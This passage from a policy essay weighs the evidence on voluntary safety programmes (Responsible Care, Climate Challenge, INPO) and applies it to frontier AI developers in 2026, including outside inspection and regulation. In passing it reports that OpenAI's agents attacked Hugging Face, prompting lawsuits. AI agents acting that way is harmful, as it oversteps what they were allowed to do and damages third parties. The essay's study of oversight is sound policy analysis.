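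The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation it proves. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Four days earlier, non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same unfair competition law, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They included Anthropic despite its reputation for caution.

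Bonta's case depends partly on OpenAI's promises about safety and security, which he calls deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the court agrees, that would mean a voluntary promise was already enforceable under ordinary consumer law. Other developers would then have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer specific ones. SB 53 would still require large developers to say something, though they wouldn't have to include numerical commitments.

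## What happened when other industries tried voluntary safety programmes?

Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poor record of making companies pollute less. In the American chemical industry, companies that joined the voluntary programme did no better than other companies and possibly did worse. In the electricity industry, only the utilities that joined at the start had lower emissions than those that stayed out. The nuclear power industry seems to have done better, with a programme backed by inspectors, an insurer and a regulator.

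The effect of voluntary safety programmes is hard to measure in frontier AI because only about nine companies build the leading models, too few for statistics, and most of them have signed some kind of safety pledge. It is easier to measure in the American chemical industry, where thousands of plants report their toxic emissions every year and only some belong to companies in the industry's programme. Researchers can use the other plants to estimate how much members' plants would have emitted if their companies had not joined.

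### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a company could not escape the blame just by being careful itself.

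The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, so a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of the study.

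King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. Companies with worse records were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test is weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

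The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. After 1990 non-members began to cut emissions faster while members kept to their earlier pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals has the same weakness, because it would not show any improvement that Anthropic had caused in all of them.

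A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered a longer period and dealt more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership would then cost Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana would be more likely to end up in the programme, although nothing about that plant had changed. If the Louisiana plant's pollution later differed from that of similar plants outside the programme, membership would be a likely cause.

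Plants in the programme produced 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline.

The method would fail if cleaner techniques spread between a company's plants, since the clean-up in New Jersey would then affect Louisiana directly. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, gives a main estimate for pollution per employee that ranges from 2 percent lower to 12 percent higher. Both versions rule out a large reduction, but it is less certain that membership made pollution worse.

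King and Lenox describe how membership could make things worse. A shared code acts as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so the public finds it harder to pick out the bad ones. A company can also point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it was not negligent, which gives it less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

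The same programme seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) compared 2,963 plants inside and outside it over the same period. Its main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Matching each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

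The gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects whether a company joins but does not directly affect its accidents. That assumption is doubtful, because a company under such pressure may run its plants more carefully in general.

If both sets of results are right, they probably differ because of who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, so managers have reason to adopt a better method when another member shows it to them. Most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on people outside the company. By analogy, this evidence suggests that a voluntary programme for AI developers would do more to prevent an agent from deleting a customer's files than to prevent a model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

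### Did outside certification help?

The chemical industry did respond to criticism. In its reply to King and Lenox, reported in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's work with helping the programme achieve its promise.

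Later measurements do not support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. A working paper on 1,460 plants, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect.

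Certification may have failed because auditors certified that a company had a management system and followed it, which left the company free to set weak targets. The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the White House accord could have the same problem.

Beyond Responsible Care, research on voluntary pollution programmes is divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

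### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

The US electricity industry's Climate Challenge programme ran from 1995 to 2000. Utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions, partly to show that a law was unnecessary. Each utility set its own commitment and reported on it annually. It faced no penalty for missing it and could leave the programme at any time.

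Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared how much carbon dioxide 132 large utilities emitted per unit of electricity. Of these, 62 had helped negotiate the rules of a voluntary programme and joined it at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions per unit than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

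The early joiners were under more pressure from the start. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on dealing with regulators, and to be among the largest sellers in their state. They had already invested more in pollution controls, while late joiners had invested less than the companies that never joined.

The main objection is that, given these differences, the early joiners might have had lower emissions anyway. Delmas and Montes-Sancho adjusted for the factors that predicted joining, but their model does not include each utility's emission rate before the programme. The size of the effect is also unclear. They report a 14.1 percent decrease for early joiners, but in their worked example a utility's emission rate falls by about 70 percent, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour.

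Late joiners could also free-ride. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already promised almost half of the cuts that the United States had pledged in 1992. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that companies joining after that could assume the programme would look successful whatever they did. Companies also faced more public pressure to join than to deliver results. For example, an advocacy group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

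AI safety frameworks show a similar pattern, with the first three scoring higher on average than the nine that followed. The electricity study is a reason not to credit the early companies with improving the later ones. Companies that already care about a problem or face scrutiny over it tend to sign up first, and their example may bring in others that change very little.

### How nuclear operators police each other

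After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It puts pressure on a badly run plant in four stages:

1. *Inspection.* A team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits the plant, watches people work and grades what it finds. These inspectors run similar plants themselves, so they are hard to fool.
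2. *Embarrassment.* INPO gives the grade to the utility's chief executive and compares plants at private meetings of the industry's leaders. An executive with a poor grade has to face people whose own plants would suffer if his had an accident.
3. *Insurance.* Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, takes INPO's grades into account in its premiums. A poor grade therefore costs money.
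4. *The regulator.* INPO can give its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that it has done so twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The last stage makes the earlier ones more effective, because an executive who ignores a private warning knows that INPO can take the problem to the regulator. INPO has rarely needed to do this.

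Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also requires reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident at another plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. This is a historical judgement with no comparison group. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty with other concentrated industries, where almost all companies tend to join a programme at once. Frontier AI is also a concentrated industry.

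### When a competitor adopts a policy

Responsible Care, Climate Challenge and INPO were all joint efforts, but a race to the top starts with one company. The best evidence on such a race comes from *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019), which examines whether a company changes its own practices after a competitor adopts a social or environmental policy.

An ordinary comparison could not answer this, because a new law or a change in public opinion might influence both companies. Cao and colleagues instead compared shareholder proposals for such policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A company where a proposal gets 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9 percent. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly random, so the two companies' competitors should also be alike on average. If competitors improve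 more when the proposal passes than when it fails, the vote is the likely cause.

For example, in 2010 a proposal on greenhouse gases passed at the electricity company IDACORP with 51.2 percent of the vote, while one on carbon dioxide failed at the coal company Massey Energy with 45.6 percent. One pair of votes can't show an effect on competitors, but Cao and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 competitors between 1997 and 2011 in a draft of the study. They counted companies as competitors if their annual filings described similar products. In the year after a narrow pass, competitors' social-responsibility ratings were 0.16 points higher than after a narrow failure, or 30 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings normally vary).

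The effect was stronger where products were more alike and where the first company carried out the policy. It did not appear among non-competitors or after votes on unrelated subjects. We would expect both results if competition caused the copying.

In a draft of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, the researchers thought that direct competitors were probably copying other companies. In the published version, they concluded that companies were responding strategically. Around the vote, share prices fell for competitors that would have more trouble catching up, which suggests that investors expected the policy to give the first company an advantage. In the two-developer example, this corresponds to a positive *k*, the pressure of comparison.

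The main objection is that a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In the draft, competitors mostly raised their ratings by starting new initiatives rather than by reducing the problems that the ratings also record. Shareholders had also pushed the first company's managers to adopt the policy, whereas a company that leads on safety acts by choice. The study is good evidence that companies copy visible policies from their competitors, but it does not show that they would match a safeguard that customers and investors never see.

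### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The table compares the three programmes with frontier AI in December 2026. Responsible Care appears as it was before certification.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Climate Challenge | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | The Department of Energy reviewed companies' own reports | Teams with staff from other utilities | Outsiders at some companies, on negotiated terms |
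| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | None | Higher premiums, and possible closure by the NRC | Fines in California and the EU |
| Shared exposure to one company's accident | Reputation | Little, though all faced a possible climate law | Reputation, regulation and part of the cost | Reputation and regulation |
| Regulator in the background | None that enforced the codes | A department that imposed no penalties | The NRC | The EU and California, with occasional federal orders |

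AI developers partly meet the *inspection* condition. METR's access at Anthropic is the most similar to INPO's access to nuclear plants, but METR is not a rival developer. The closest that developers have come to inspecting each other was in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Nuclear operators let their peers examine their plants, but neither company let the other's staff examine how it trains and secures its models.

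*Sanctions* on AI developers are weak. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer can limit that risk by promising little. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the minority of free riders are forced to comply too. No AI industry body can force xAI or DeepSeek to comply.

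AI developers have only partial *shared exposure* to one another's failures. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that one company's failure often harms its whole industry. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, state attorneys general called for regulation of all large developers, and non-profit groups sued five companies together. But Anthropic would not have to help pay for a catastrophe caused by an xAI model. If developers had to cover part of each other's damages, as nuclear reactor owners do, each would have a direct financial reason to want the others inspected.

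A shared reputation also gives companies less reason to fix a problem than a shared danger does. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas chemical companies mainly stood to lose public goodwill. They could protect that goodwill by improving their image, without fixing the pollution.

Europe has *a regulator in the background*, because the Commission can fine developers. The US government showed that it can intervene when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, but it has no AI equivalent of the NRC, which licenses every reactor and has its own inspectors. An outside evaluator who finds something alarming at an American AI company therefore has no such federal body to take it to.

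### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear utilities did not compete much with each other, because government regulation limited competition in electricity. A utility lost little by showing its methods to another, and it could take time to fix a plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and they guard their methods, so an AI version of INPO would probably have to rely more on independent inspectors than on rivals' staff.

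The small number of frontier developers may help voluntary safety efforts. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one member may value the shared benefit enough to pay more than its share. They suggest that Du Pont was in this position in the chemical industry. Anthropic could be in a similar position. However, a large company's willingness to pay did not stop other chemical companies from joining Responsible Care and doing little.

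Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like. AI evaluators are still working out how to tell whether a model is dangerous, and developers can change their models several times a year. Even a strict inspector could approve a dangerous model if the right test does not exist yet.

AI safety programmes are much harder to evaluate than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report how many pounds of each toxic substance they released. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no comparable annual figure, and the catastrophes their frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so an ineffective framework can have the same record as an effective one.
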